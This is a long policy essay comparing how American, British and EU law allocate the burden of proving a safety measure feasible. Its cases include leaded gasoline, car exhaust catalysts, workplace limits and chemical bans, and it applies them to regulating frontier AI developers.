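The court decided only whether EPA had a rational basis for concluding that leaded gasoline was dangerous, and it said that it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate. The record was more than 10,000 pages long and contained support for almost any conclusion. A different head of EPA could lawfully have declined to regulate lead on the same evidence, so who made the decision mattered at least as much as the standard of proof.

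Stronger evidence came after lead use began to fall. In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), also in the Environmental Law Reporter, the same court called the new evidence "compelling". Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in gasoline fell from 105,000 to 50,000 tons per half-year. The average level in Americans' blood closely tracked this decline, falling from 16 to less than 10 micrograms per deciliter. Blood lead also peaked each summer along with gasoline lead, which neither paint nor food could explain. Much of this evidence existed only because lead use had dropped, so a regulator who insisted on having it before acting might have waited a long time.

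### The small refiners' claim

Many small refineries lacked the equipment to replace the octane that lead supplied. In 1977 Congress gave them looser limits until October 1982. The smallest could use 2.65 grams of lead per gallon, more than five times the limit that large refiners had to meet from 1980. Senator Muskie said the looser limits would give small refiners time to install equipment "or to make alternate plans".

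In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits. Loeb writes in *Leading the Charge* that all sides expected weaker rules, but in October 1982 EPA tightened them. It set a uniform limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, which small refiners had to meet by July 1983.

Part of Loeb's explanation is that the public strongly opposed deregulation. He also points to refiners that had already invested in making high-octane unleaded fuel and realized they had more to gain from holding their competitors to the same standard than from weakening it. Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon joined the small refiners' lawsuit on EPA's side. They stood to gain because the rule would hurt smaller rivals, but their support made it hard to claim that the industry as a whole could not comply. An AI regulator might likewise look for a developer that has already paid for a safety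 measure, because that developer has a reason to contradict rivals who call it infeasible.

Thirteen small refiners together challenged the 1982 rule. EPA had based its feasibility finding largely on a computer model run by a contractor, Sobotka & Company. The model treated all small refineries as a single refinery with average costs and equipment, which makes sense only if a refinery short of octane can buy what it needs from a better-equipped one. Sobotka acknowledged that the model assumed unlimited trading at no cost and therefore understated the cost of complying. The refiners did not dispute that they had enough octane-making capacity as a group. They said that EPA had not shown that most individual refineries could comply, and that the scheme for trading lead credits was untested.

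The small refiners had not challenged the model during the comment period, but the court held that EPA still had to justify the model's key assumption. The court found enough evidence to support it. Refiners had long bought and sold high-octane components, and 17 small refineries probably could not have made salable gasoline without buying them, even with 3 or 4 grams of lead per gallon. Because the industry was competitive, a refiner with spare capacity would presumably sell credits at the right price, and similar markets had developed under other federal programs. The court upheld the 1.10-gram limit.

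EPA was assessing feasibility for the industry as a whole and had not claimed that every refinery would survive. In the court's words, the agency was willing to let those that could not comply "fall by the wayside". The small refiners were worried about individual firms, so both they and EPA could be right.

The small refiners won on timing. The court struck down EPA's interim limit of 1.90 grams, mainly for lack of notice. EPA had announced the limit two days before it took effect, after telling small refiners earlier that year that they could put off buying equipment and that the final rule would leave them time to install it. EPA called the limit a slight reduction from their average of 2.17 grams, but that average included blenders, which make gasoline by mixing purchased components. EPA's figure for small refineries that process crude oil was 2.36 grams, and the refiners argued that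 it should be 2.50. EPA expected the rest of the reduction to come from credits. The court accepted that a credit market would develop, but called it "implausible" that one would "spring up overnight".

The trading scheme made the stricter limit feasible in eight months, but two days was too short for it to make even the looser limit feasible. A regulator who dismissed everything the small refiners said as self-interested would have missed that problem with the deadline.

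### EPA's 1985 estimate of costs and benefits

In early 1985, EPA cut the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.50 starting in July and 0.10 starting in January 1986. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated the effects for the agency.

Analysts estimated the cost of the rule using a model of the refining industry with about 350 equations, which finds the cheapest way to make a given set of products. They ran it once with the old lead limit and once with the new one, and took the difference as the cost. If the model overstated refineries' flexibility, it would do so in both runs, and much of the error would cancel out. They also assumed that refiners could not build new equipment before 1988.

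The predicted cost was $608 million in 1986, falling to $441 million in 1992 because demand for leaded gasoline was shrinking anyway. The 1986 figure works out to about 0.6 cents for each gallon of gasoline, leaded or unleaded, that Americans were expected to buy that year. Ethyl had estimated 2.6 cents in 1965, but that was for removing lead from the whole supply, and about 60 percent of gasoline was already unleaded by 1985.

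| Predicted effect (millions of 1983 dollars) | 1986 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Children's health and schooling | 600 | 358 |
| Other pollutants | 222 | 248 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 | 749 |
| Fuel economy | 187 | 164 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 | 4,691 |
| Refining cost | 608 | 441 |
| Net benefit without blood pressure | 1,316 | 1,079 |
| Net benefit with blood pressure | 7,213 | 5,770 |

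Most of the estimated benefit comes from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, and most of that from avoided deaths, which the analysts valued at $1 million each. EPA did not rely on the blood pressure estimates because the studies behind them had only just appeared. Without them, the benefits are still about three times the cost, largely because drivers would spend less on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes. The estimated benefit to children roughly equals the cost in 1986 and falls short of it in 1992. That estimate is deliberately low, because it counts only about $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra schooling for each child whom the rule would keep below 25 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. It counts nothing for lasting damage or for children who would have been below that level anyway.

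The Lead Industries Association commissioned a rival estimate from the consultants Turner-Mason Associates, who put the 1988 cost at $995 million, compared with $503 million in EPA's draft. Turner-Mason divided the industry into six groups of refineries, while EPA used a national model, which critics had said hid the difficulties of individual plants. To test whether this difference explained the gap, Schwartz and colleagues put the consultants' other assumptions into the national model one at a time. The result was $1,016 million, slightly more than Turner-Mason's figure, so the gap came from the assumptions, not the level of detail. EPA adopted some of these assumptions, including a less favorable one about how much high-octane gasoline refineries could produce, and its final estimate for 1988 was $532 million. It rejected others, such as an annual charge for new equipment of 27 percent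 after inflation, where EPA used 15 percent.

Unleaded gasoline cost about 7 cents a gallon more than leaded at the pump, but most of that difference was markup. Some commenters argued that the pump prices proved EPA wrong, because its model put the difference in manufacturing cost at less than 2 cents. But refiners told EPA that the difference was about 2 cents, and they traded the two fuels with each other at a gap of 2 to 2.5 cents. The two grades also used the same pipelines and trucks, so distribution did not explain the rest. Schwartz and colleagues suggested that filling stations advertised cheap leaded gasoline to attract customers, or charged more for unleaded because its buyers were less sensitive to price.

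Amoco, which criticized EPA's estimates as too low, reported that market prices implied a cost of about 20 cents to raise a barrel of gasoline by one octane number. The model gave 16.7 cents in the same year's dollars. Schwartz and colleagues called the figures very similar, but Amoco's was a fifth higher, so the model may have somewhat underestimated the cost.

EPA stopped at 0.10 grams partly because of a claim that valve seats in older engines might wear out without any lead. Laboratory and track tests had found such damage at sustained high speeds and under heavy loads. But the U.S. Army had switched many kinds of vehicles and equipment to unleaded gasoline in the mid-1970s with no detectable increase in valve problems. A problem that appears in tests can be rare in ordinary use. EPA was still weighing the evidence in 1985, and lead remained legal in motor gasoline until 1996.

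### What lead credits revealed about cost

The 1982 rule limited gasoline to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon, but refineries could trade credits. A refinery could make gasoline with 1.20 grams per gallon if it bought credits from another that made the same amount with 1.00. From 1985, refiners could also bank unused credits and use them in 1986 or 1987, when the limit was tighter. A refinery that made five million gallons at 0.90 grams per gallon in the spring of 1985, when the limit was still 1.10, could bank credits for one million grams of lead.

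Refiners have a reason to overstate the cost of removing lead at a hearing, because a high figure may lead to a weaker rule. Once credits can be traded, a refiner loses money if it acts on the exaggeration. Suppose a refiner says that removing a gram costs 10 cents, while credits sell for 2 cents. If the claim is true, the refiner can buy credits and comply for 2 cents a gram. If its real cost is 1 cent, it can make a profit by removing the lead and selling credits. The credit price therefore tends to settle near the cost of removing the last gram needed to meet the limit, regardless of what refiners said at the hearing.

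Evidence on actual credit prices is thin because EPA did not collect comprehensive data. Newell and Rogers cite anecdotal evidence that credits cost less than 1 cent a gram before banking began and 2 to 5 cents afterward. In the 1982 rulemaking, EPA had predicted about 1 cent, and Schwartz and colleagues report that actual prices were slightly lower. EPA's projections for the 1985 rule imply that it would remove about 38 billion grams of lead in 1986 at an average cost of 1.6 cents a gram. The last gram should cost more to remove than the average one, so prices of 2 to 5 cents are roughly consistent with EPA's forecast, though they would also fit a somewhat higher total cost.

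EPA predicted that refiners would bank between 7.0 and 9.1 billion grams of lead, saving $173 million to $226 million. They banked 10.6 billion, starting as soon as the rules allowed. Evidently, many companies could cut lead faster than the law required when they had a reason to. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and banking together saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with imposing the same limit on every refinery.

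This is still not a full measurement of what the rule actually cost. Newell and Rogers think the benefits probably outweighed the costs by ten to one, but that ratio seems to depend heavily on EPA's own forecasts. One rule also cannot show how accurate such forecasts usually are.

Another limitation of credit prices as evidence is that they appear only after a rule is in force, so they could not have settled the 1982 argument about whether to adopt one. Trading also requires interchangeable units. A gram of lead does about the same harm whichever refinery adds it, but a strong safeguard on one company's AI model does not make up for a weak one on another's.

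### Closures, false credits and MTBE

Some small refineries closed, as the industry had warned, but it is hard to say how many closed because of the lead rules. Federal price and allocation controls had favored small refineries during the 1970s, and the number of U.S. refineries rose from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. The Reagan administration removed the remaining controls in 1981, and within two years the number had fallen back to about its 1973 level. Much of that decline therefore came before small refiners had to meet the uniform limit in July 1983. Newell and Rogers attribute the closures to both the lead rules and other economic and regulatory changes. They add that trading left small refineries better off than the same limit would have without it.

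Enforcement was harder than EPA expected. Because the limit was an average per gallon, anyone who diluted leaded gasoline could create credits. Large service stations began mixing in alcohol, the anti-knock fuel Midgley had driven on in 1921, and selling the credits. EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries. By early 1985 some 300 of these blenders were also reporting trades, and within a year their number had doubled. Their reports were full of errors, and false credits could be resold several times before EPA noticed. After it began auditing suspect companies, EPA issued 17 violation notices in 1987 alone, with proposed penalties of more than $54 million. Newell and Rogers think EPA could have avoided many of these problems by limiting trading to traditional refiners, but might then have lost a cheap way of cutting lead.

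Lead use fell more slowly than EPA had projected in 1982 because many drivers put leaded gasoline, which was cheaper and had higher octane, in cars built for unleaded. A 1983 survey found this misfueling in about 15.5 percent of such cars, up from 13.5 percent the year before. The leaded fuel also destroyed the cars' catalytic converters.

Refiners replaced the lead partly with better processing and partly with other additives. According to Newell and Rogers, additives including methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE) replaced about a third of the octane lost in the final phase. Schwartz and colleagues had left MTBE out of their main estimate, although refiners were already using about 13,000 barrels of it a day. This was a cautious assumption about cost because it gave refiners one less option, but it also meant the estimate omitted an additive that refiners went on to use in place of lead.

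MTBE, which dissolves easily in water, later leaked from underground fuel tanks and contaminated wells, and California and other states banned it. By then, federal rules for cleaner-burning gasoline had greatly increased its use, so removing lead was only partly responsible for the contamination. EPA might have examined MTBE earlier if it had been required to make Section 211's finding on substitutes, but it wasn't, because it had cut lead to 0.10 grams instead of prohibiting it. MTBE would probably have passed anyway, since the test was only whether a substitute would endanger health as much as lead did.

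## How existing law assigns the burden on feasibility

The 1970 law that let EPA restrict lead also limited exhaust from new cars, and for those limits Congress made carmakers prove infeasibility. Hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from 1975 models had to be at least 90 percent below the 1970 limits, which meant 0.41 and 3.4 grams per mile. Nobody knew whether the industry could do this in time. Lawyers call such a requirement a technology-forcing standard because it is meant to make firms develop technology they don't yet have.

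The law let a carmaker ask EPA for a one-year suspension, but the company had to have "established" that effective control technology did not exist, or had not existed for long enough to use in 1975 cars. EPA also had to find that the suspension was essential to the public interest, that the company had made all good-faith efforts, and that a study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated that the technology was available.

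Congress had reason to doubt the carmakers' claims about feasibility. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls. According to the historian Lee Vinsel in *Establishing the State of the Art*, the settlement forbade the companies to share research on emission controls, and as a side effect nobody had an overview of what the industry could do.

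### Five hundred test cars

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, followed by International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM). EPA had 60 days to decide. It held hearings and subpoenaed data from other carmakers and from makers of catalysts, exhaust devices that convert pollutants into harmless gases. The data covered 500 test vehicles, 384 run by carmakers and 116 by suppliers. Only one car had met both limits, and no car had run 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required cars to comply.

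William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused all five applications in May. He complained that the companies often had not described the car or the emission controls they were testing, had adjusted engines without explaining why, and had seldom repeated a test that gave an odd result. His staff therefore calculated what the best systems would do. They took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, corrected them for such things as lead in the fuel, and applied a formula:

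emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Whether a car is predicted to meet the limit depends heavily on the deterioration factor. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, EPA used 0.80, which implies that the car gets cleaner with age, while the National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. If a car emits 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, which is within the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's gives 0.75, nearly twice the limit.

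For Chrysler, EPA relied on one car and discarded some of its bad readings, which it blamed on faults outside the catalyst. No GM test car had the type of catalyst that EPA thought best, so EPA took GM cars with no catalyst and calculated how much pollution a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would remove. Its forecast for the three biggest carmakers rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car. The Academy had concluded that the technology was "not available at this time", although it thought the larger companies might succeed under certain conditions.

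### What the carmakers and EPA each had to show

Four of the companies sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA. The court first placed the burden of production on the carmakers. They had to present data showing that they could not comply, because the party that controls the relevant information normally has that duty. The court held that they had met this burden.

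EPA said the data were too limited to establish anything. The court thought this came close to demanding proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The companies had submitted all the existing data, and EPA had not specifically asked for more.

The court agreed that EPA could, in principle, deny an application based on a forecast. The technology did not have to exist in 1972, since engineers could keep improving it for much of the time before production. But the only actual measurements suggested that the technology would not be ready, so EPA had to show that its forecasting method was reliable. EPA had devised the method and knew it best, just as the carmakers knew their own tests best. Without this requirement, the companies would have had to prove a negative by rebutting a calculation they had not seen before the decision.

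The court set the standard of proof at a preponderance of the evidence, partly because it thought wrongly refusing a suspension would do more harm than wrongly granting one. It found that the carmakers had met this standard. EPA's unexplained assumptions, its departures from the Academy's method and its failure to estimate its margin of error left "grave doubts" about whether the technology was available.

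This departs from the statute's text. The carmakers formally kept the burden of persuasion, but doubts about EPA's forecast now counted against EPA. The court conceded that it was not using "burden of proof" in the conventional sense. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who agreed with the result, wrote that he did not fully understand the approach. He would have weighed the public interest openly instead of through the burden of proof. He also thought judges should require EPA to open its method to challenge at the hearing, rather than assess deterioration factors themselves.

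The ruling also has a gap that matters for AI. A company that has done little testing can truthfully hand over all its results, and its few failures will then be the only measurements available. The requirement of good-faith effort was supposed to prevent this, but EPA had expressly declined to decide whether it was met. A frontier developer that had spent a week on a filter could likewise satisfy the burden of production unless someone asked how hard it had tried.

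### Which mistake could be corrected

George Allen, an EPA enforcement official on the hearing panel, had argued that EPA should refuse to suspend the limits if in doubt, because it could correct a mistaken refusal but probably not a mistaken suspension. If EPA refused and nobody could comply in 1975, the companies could apply again and EPA could relax the limits. If EPA suspended the limits and the technology turned out to exist, it would be too late to do much about it, because companies would have relied on the decision.

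The court answered that a late correction would hurt the company that had done more to comply. Cars with strong emission controls cost more, accelerated worse and tended to stall when cold. If one carmaker equipped its factories to build such cars and a big rival failed to, EPA would not shut the rival down, because about one American job in seven depended on making cars. It would probably relax the limits to whatever the rival could manage, leaving the leader with a more expensive car that drove worse. The judges believed Ford was ahead of GM and found it ironic that this lead might harm it.

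A one-year delay, by contrast, seemed unlikely to do much harm. Hydrocarbon emissions from 1974 models were already 80 percent below those of uncontrolled cars, and the Academy expected a year's suspension to have little effect on total pollution. Strict limits might even make the air worse for a while if drivers disliked the new cars and kept their old ones.

I don't think either argument is decisive, but the court's point about the leader is a serious objection to Allen's argument, and it also applies to AI.

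A developer that builds an expensive safeguard by the deadline is at a disadvantage if the regulator then excuses developers that did not. However, the court's view that delay would do little harm depended on the suspension lasting only one year.

### What happened to the limits and the catalysts

EPA held new hearings in March 1973, and this time it showed the carmakers its method in advance. Ruckelshaus's second decision appears in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). His staff now ran 250,000 calculations to allow for variation between cars and between tests, and reported only results in which they had 95 percent confidence. They concluded that GM could meet the original limits with at least 93 percent of its sales, Ford with 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester with 26 percent, and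 Chrysler with none. The industry as a whole could meet them with 66 percent, which Ruckelshaus thought too low to satisfy demand for cars.

Two months earlier, the judges had thought GM was lagging, but it was now well ahead of Ford. Six cars from GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end, and two came close. The judges' worry about penalizing the leader was reasonable, but they seem to have had outdated information about which company was leading.

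Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April, mainly because of concerns about production. The carmakers warned that fitting about ten million catalysts in the first year, with no experience of mass-producing them, could halt assembly lines. He wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers. But two suppliers, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, gave similar warnings, even though a delay would cost them sales. He was less impressed by claims that catalysts would fail on the road. Chrysler reported failure rates of up to 40 percent, but one of its badly melted catalysts still removed 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide.

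He also set interim limits for 1975 that were about half as high as those for 1974, and stricter ones for California, which bought about a tenth of new cars. He meant the California limits to force every carmaker to start using catalysts there.

The catalysts spread much further than that. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) reports that GM put them on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75 percent, Ford on 70 percent and American Motors on a third. A *Science* article reprinted in *Clean Air Act* (Muskie, 1975) gives 85 percent for GM and says that in 1973 the company had called catalysts on its 1975 models out of the question. That account is a little unfair to GM, which had proposed starting with California. But the company evidently could produce catalysts at scale within two years. It also had a reason to, because engineers could tune an engine for efficiency once a catalyst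 was cleaning the exhaust, and GM told Congress that the fuel savings would cover the $150 price.

None of this proves that the carmakers could have met the original limits in 1975. Once EPA had granted the suspension, their catalysts had to meet only the interim limits, so nobody could find out.

Congress and EPA extended the one-year delay three times. Congress put the limits off again in 1974, and EPA granted another year in 1975, citing a fear that catalysts gave off dangerous sulfates. Dexter says this danger never materialized. Congress postponed the limits once more in 1977. The hydrocarbon limit first applied to 1980 models, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit followed a year or two after that. Allen was right that a delay would be hard to reverse, although high fuel prices and a weak economy contributed at least as much to the later postponements as the 1973 ruling did.

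Other companies showed that the limits were technically achievable. In December 1972, two months before the court ruled, EPA certified that a small Honda engine met them without a catalyst. Ruckelshaus accepted that such engines worked but found that the industry could not switch to them in time. In 1976 California tested a Volvo with a three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides. The car met even the strictest limits Congress had proposed and got better mileage than dirtier Volvos. A GM vice president had called that technology "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. The carmakers were wrong if they meant that no method existed, but they had a much better case that they could not build ten million clean cars by 1975.

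### A lighter burden when the deadline is distant

Eight years later the same court let EPA rely on a technology that was not yet ready. EPA had limited soot from diesel cars to 0.60 grams per mile starting with 1982 models and 0.20 grams starting with 1985 models. Carmakers challenged only the stricter limit, which EPA expected them to meet with a trap-oxidizer, a filter that burns off the soot it catches. The most durable one had lasted 12,800 miles, about a quarter of the required distance. GM argued that no such limit was justified until someone had solved the remaining problems.

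The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981) upheld the stricter limit. EPA had to answer any theoretical objections, identify the main steps still needed, and give plausible reasons to think the industry could complete each one in time. It did not have to solve the engineering problems itself. The court explained that in 1973 production had been so close that relaxing the limits late would have hurt companies that had prepared to meet them, whereas EPA now had several years to notice and correct a mistake before anyone built the cars.

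EPA did turn out to be too optimistic. In 1984, before the 1985 models went into production, it postponed the stricter limit to 1987 models because the traps were not ready. This is the kind of correction Allen had in mind.

### Workplace safety: the agency shows feasibility first

American workplace law puts the initial burden of proving feasibility on the regulator. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires OSHA to set the limit on a toxic substance that best protects workers "to the extent feasible". OSHA must support its findings with substantial evidence, meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, even if another might not.

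OSHA must also show that the risk it wants to regulate is significant. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit of one part per million for benzene, a solvent that causes leukemia. The agency had assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise. The leading opinion said that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit of ten parts per million more likely than not left workers at significant risk. OSHA issued the same one-part limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

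In the cotton dust case of 1981, textile companies argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and benefits of its dust limits. OSHA estimated the cost at $656.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the companies' argument, holding that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that Congress had already placed workers' health above every consideration except those that make protecting it unachievable. That reading also limited what OSHA could require. The agency had rejected a union proposal for a limit half as high as its own because the industry did not have the technology to meet it.

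*OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, bases its account of how much proof OSHA needs on the D.C. Circuit's 1980 decision on lead in workplaces. To show feasibility, OSHA can point to technology that is already in use, or that someone has conceived and could refine and distribute by the deadline. It must also estimate the cost and show that the industry would probably survive with its competitive structure intact, even if some marginal firms would not.

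The Lead Industries Association had read the lead rule as making no exception for employers who found compliance impossible, and argued that OSHA therefore had to prove feasibility for every workplace. The court read the rule less strictly and required OSHA to show only that a typical firm could probably comply in most of its operations. That showing created a presumption of feasibility, which an employer could later rebut by proving that compliance was infeasible. Crooker, the contractor working near live power lines, had the burden at this later stage.

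Even this lighter burden produced long disputes. The court sent the findings for some industries back to OSHA, which published revised ones in *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981). Ten years later, six industries were still contesting them before the D.C. Circuit (1991).

The burden may also make OSHA less ambitious. The agency learns what firms can do mainly through slow site visits and surveys, and *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* argues that this makes it hard to require much more than common industry practice. In 2006 OSHA wanted to limit hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen used in plating and welding, to 1 microgram per cubic meter of air. It settled on 5 because too many workplaces could not reach 1 without respirators. It estimated that exposure at 5 throughout a career would cause between 10 and 45 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, a risk it called "clearly significant".

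### Britain and the European Union: the firm must prove it

British law puts the burden on the employer from the start. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, an employer accused of failing to do so must prove, on the balance of probabilities (the British term for a preponderance of the evidence), that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, courts have asked whether the cost of a precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer therefore cannot win just by showing that the cost somewhat exceeded the benefit.

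This is unusual in a criminal case, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything. In *R v Davies* (2002) the Court of Appeal held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers know what precautions they considered and what these would have cost. The prosecution still has to prove that the employer exposed someone to a risk. The safety regulator wins more than nine in ten of its prosecutions, but this is weak evidence of section 40's effect because many defendants plead guilty and the regulator can choose strong cases.

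The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, bans the use of certain very hazardous substances after a set date unless the European Commission authorizes it. Each applicant must submit an analysis of alternatives. An applicant that cannot show that the risk is adequately controlled must show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

An EU dispute over lead chromate pigments established that a company applying for authorization loses when the evidence on alternatives is unclear. The European Commission had allowed a company to keep selling the pigments for uses that included road markings, and Sweden objected that safer pigments were available. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorization because the Commission had granted it while still uncertain about the alternatives. The Commission's appeal largely failed in 2021.

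Yet REACH has not been especially quick. A company that applies by the deadline may keep using the substance until the Commission decides. The pigment maker applied in 2013, the ban date passed in 2015, and the Commission decided in 2016. The Commission has refused very few applications. But nobody applied to keep using some of the listed substances, which suggests that their users could manage without them.

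### Toxic chemicals and defective products: the other side must prove it

Before 2016, the U.S. Toxic Substances Control Act gave EPA a heavier burden than OSHA's. EPA had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk and that its rule was the "least burdensome" way to give adequate protection. After ten years of work, EPA banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). It held that EPA should have assessed less burdensome options before choosing a ban, and should have examined the dangers of likely substitutes.

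EPA had relied on waivers for products that had no substitute yet. It expected manufacturers to invent substitutes, and those that failed could apply for an exemption. The Fifth Circuit held that the waivers did not reduce what EPA had to prove, because they would shift the burden to manufacturers. In a case about workplace lead, the D.C. Circuit had treated the possibility of later relief as a reason to require less proof from OSHA at first. Both laws required "substantial evidence," so that phrase cannot explain the different results.

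EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this general power until after Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In 2024, it banned the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

Under product liability law in many American states, an injured person who claims that a product's design was defective must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. They usually don't need a working prototype if an expert can explain convincingly that the design was feasible. They can also ask a court to order the manufacturer to hand over its internal documents, which many regulators cannot do. But in California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court's reason was that the manufacturer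 has most of the evidence.

### The rules compared

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | Who loses if it is unclear | Standard | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car exhaust suspensions (1973) | Carmakers produce tests; EPA must support a contrary forecast | EPA, once the tests show failure | Preponderance | Final limits at least five years late; catalysts on most 1975 cars |
| US diesel soot limit (1981) | EPA | EPA, but only if its reasons are not plausible | Reasoned explanation | Court upheld the limit; EPA later delayed it two years |
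| US workplace limits | OSHA for the rule; the employer for an exception | OSHA at first, then the employer | Substantial evidence for the rule | Limits upheld, but often slow and close to existing practice |
| UK section 40 | The accused employer | The accused employer | Balance of probabilities | Most prosecutions succeed, for several reasons |
| EU REACH authorization | The applicant | The applicant | No fixed probability; real doubt means refusal | Few refusals; some users gave up the substance without applying |
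| US toxic substances law before 2016 | EPA | EPA | Substantial evidence that the rule is the least burdensome | Asbestos ban overturned; no new bans for decades |
| US design defects, in many states | The injured person, using the manufacturer's documents | The injured person | Preponderance | Varies by state and case |

### What goes with speed

The rule that applies while a dispute is pending seems to matter at least as much as the formal burden of proof. Carmakers faced limits that would take effect unless EPA suspended them, so they had to prepare even while insisting they could not comply. American employers could keep following the 1971 limit for silica dust until OSHA finished proving its case for a new one in 2016. REACH puts the burden on the applicant but lets it keep using the substance while its application is pending, which removes much of the pressure to finish quickly.

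Regulation also moved faster when someone outside the regulated firms could show what was possible. In March 1964 carmakers told California they could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices as practical and affordable, three of them from independent suppliers. By August the carmakers had found they could fit their own controls to 1966 models. But suppliers may lose business for speaking up. The catalyst maker Engelhard said Chrysler dropped it for publicly contradicting Chrysler in 1972. Chrysler said the reasons were economic.

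It is much harder to say that any of these features caused the speed. Congress wrote the car limits itself when public support was strong, and they applied to a handful of large companies making similar products, whereas the Toxic Substances Control Act covered tens of thousands of chemicals. OSHA has also worked at very different speeds under the same statutory burden. In 1974 it issued a strict limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, in less than a year. Between 1981 and 2010 its standards took more than seven years on average, according to Congress's auditors. Courts had by then made OSHA prove more about risk, but presidents had also added reviews, and some administrations wanted fewer rules.

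The 2016 change to the toxic substances law comes closest here to a before-and-after test. Bans followed once Congress lightened EPA's burden. But Congress also gave EPA deadlines and let it charge companies fees to fund the work, so the bans cannot be attributed to the lighter burden alone. The asbestos ban still took another eight years.

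## Choosing the burden and the standard of proof for AI developers

A legislature could copy Britain and make developers prove that a safety measure is infeasible, or copy American workplace law and make the regulator first prove that the measure is feasible. Most people who write about the burden of proof in AI ask instead whether developers must prove that their models are safe. *Taking control* (2023), for example, proposes to prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer offers affirmative evidence of safety. Such arguments apply only partly to feasibility.

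### Why developers should have to prove infeasibility

Developers have most of the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that it is more efficient to make them identify adequate safety practices, because they know much more than regulators and a rule for frontier models would cover few companies. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that outside experts are not fully independent. Former employees of the developers founded many of the leading organizations that test frontier models, and some probably still own shares in their old companies. These organizations also depend on the companies for access to the models.

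These arguments might justify only requiring developers to hand over their data. That requirement, the burden of production, doesn't settle who should lose if the data are inconclusive. Handing over data can also overwhelm a regulator. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on federal AI policy, describes the risk of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

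The best answer to the critic is that a developer who has done little testing has little evidence to hand over, so it may benefit from not having looked if it bears only the burden of production. If it also bears the burden of persuasion, the missing evidence counts against it.

Developers may also gain from delay. If no requirement applies until the regulator has proved feasibility, a developer can keep selling its model without the safeguard until then. However, the laws on car exhaust and chemicals suggest that this gain depends mostly on which rule applies during the dispute, which a legislature can decide separately from the burden of proof. Not all developers gain from delay, either. One that has already built a safeguard may want the regulator to impose it on rivals, and may be too quick to say that they can adopt it.

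Finally, developers can most easily find out whether a safety measure is feasible. A developer can run a filter on a week of real questions and count how many legitimate ones it blocks, whereas the regulator would first need the model, the questions and the engineers. But developers would often prefer not to find a working method. As a partial remedy, Ramakrishnan suggests extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution might plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This would give developers a reason to learn what their rivals can do, but it would not help with a measure that nobody has adopted.

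### Why they should not

One objection is that nobody can prove a negative. This objection is strongest when the developer has to prove safety, and *Taking control* itself concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes something less than proof, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, for instance because it lacks the ability or because controls would stop it. Six British industries already use safety cases.

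Infeasibility should be easier to argue for than safety because the claim is narrower. It concerns one measure, one model and one deadline, so the developer doesn't need to prove that no method could ever work.

Cost is a more serious objection. If proving a measure infeasible takes $5 million of testing, that is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdensome requirements that unfairly favor established companies. The usual reply is to exempt developers that spend less than a certain amount of money or computing power on a model, but a small company may release a dangerous model too. It might be better to let small developers rely on evidence that larger ones have produced about comparable models.

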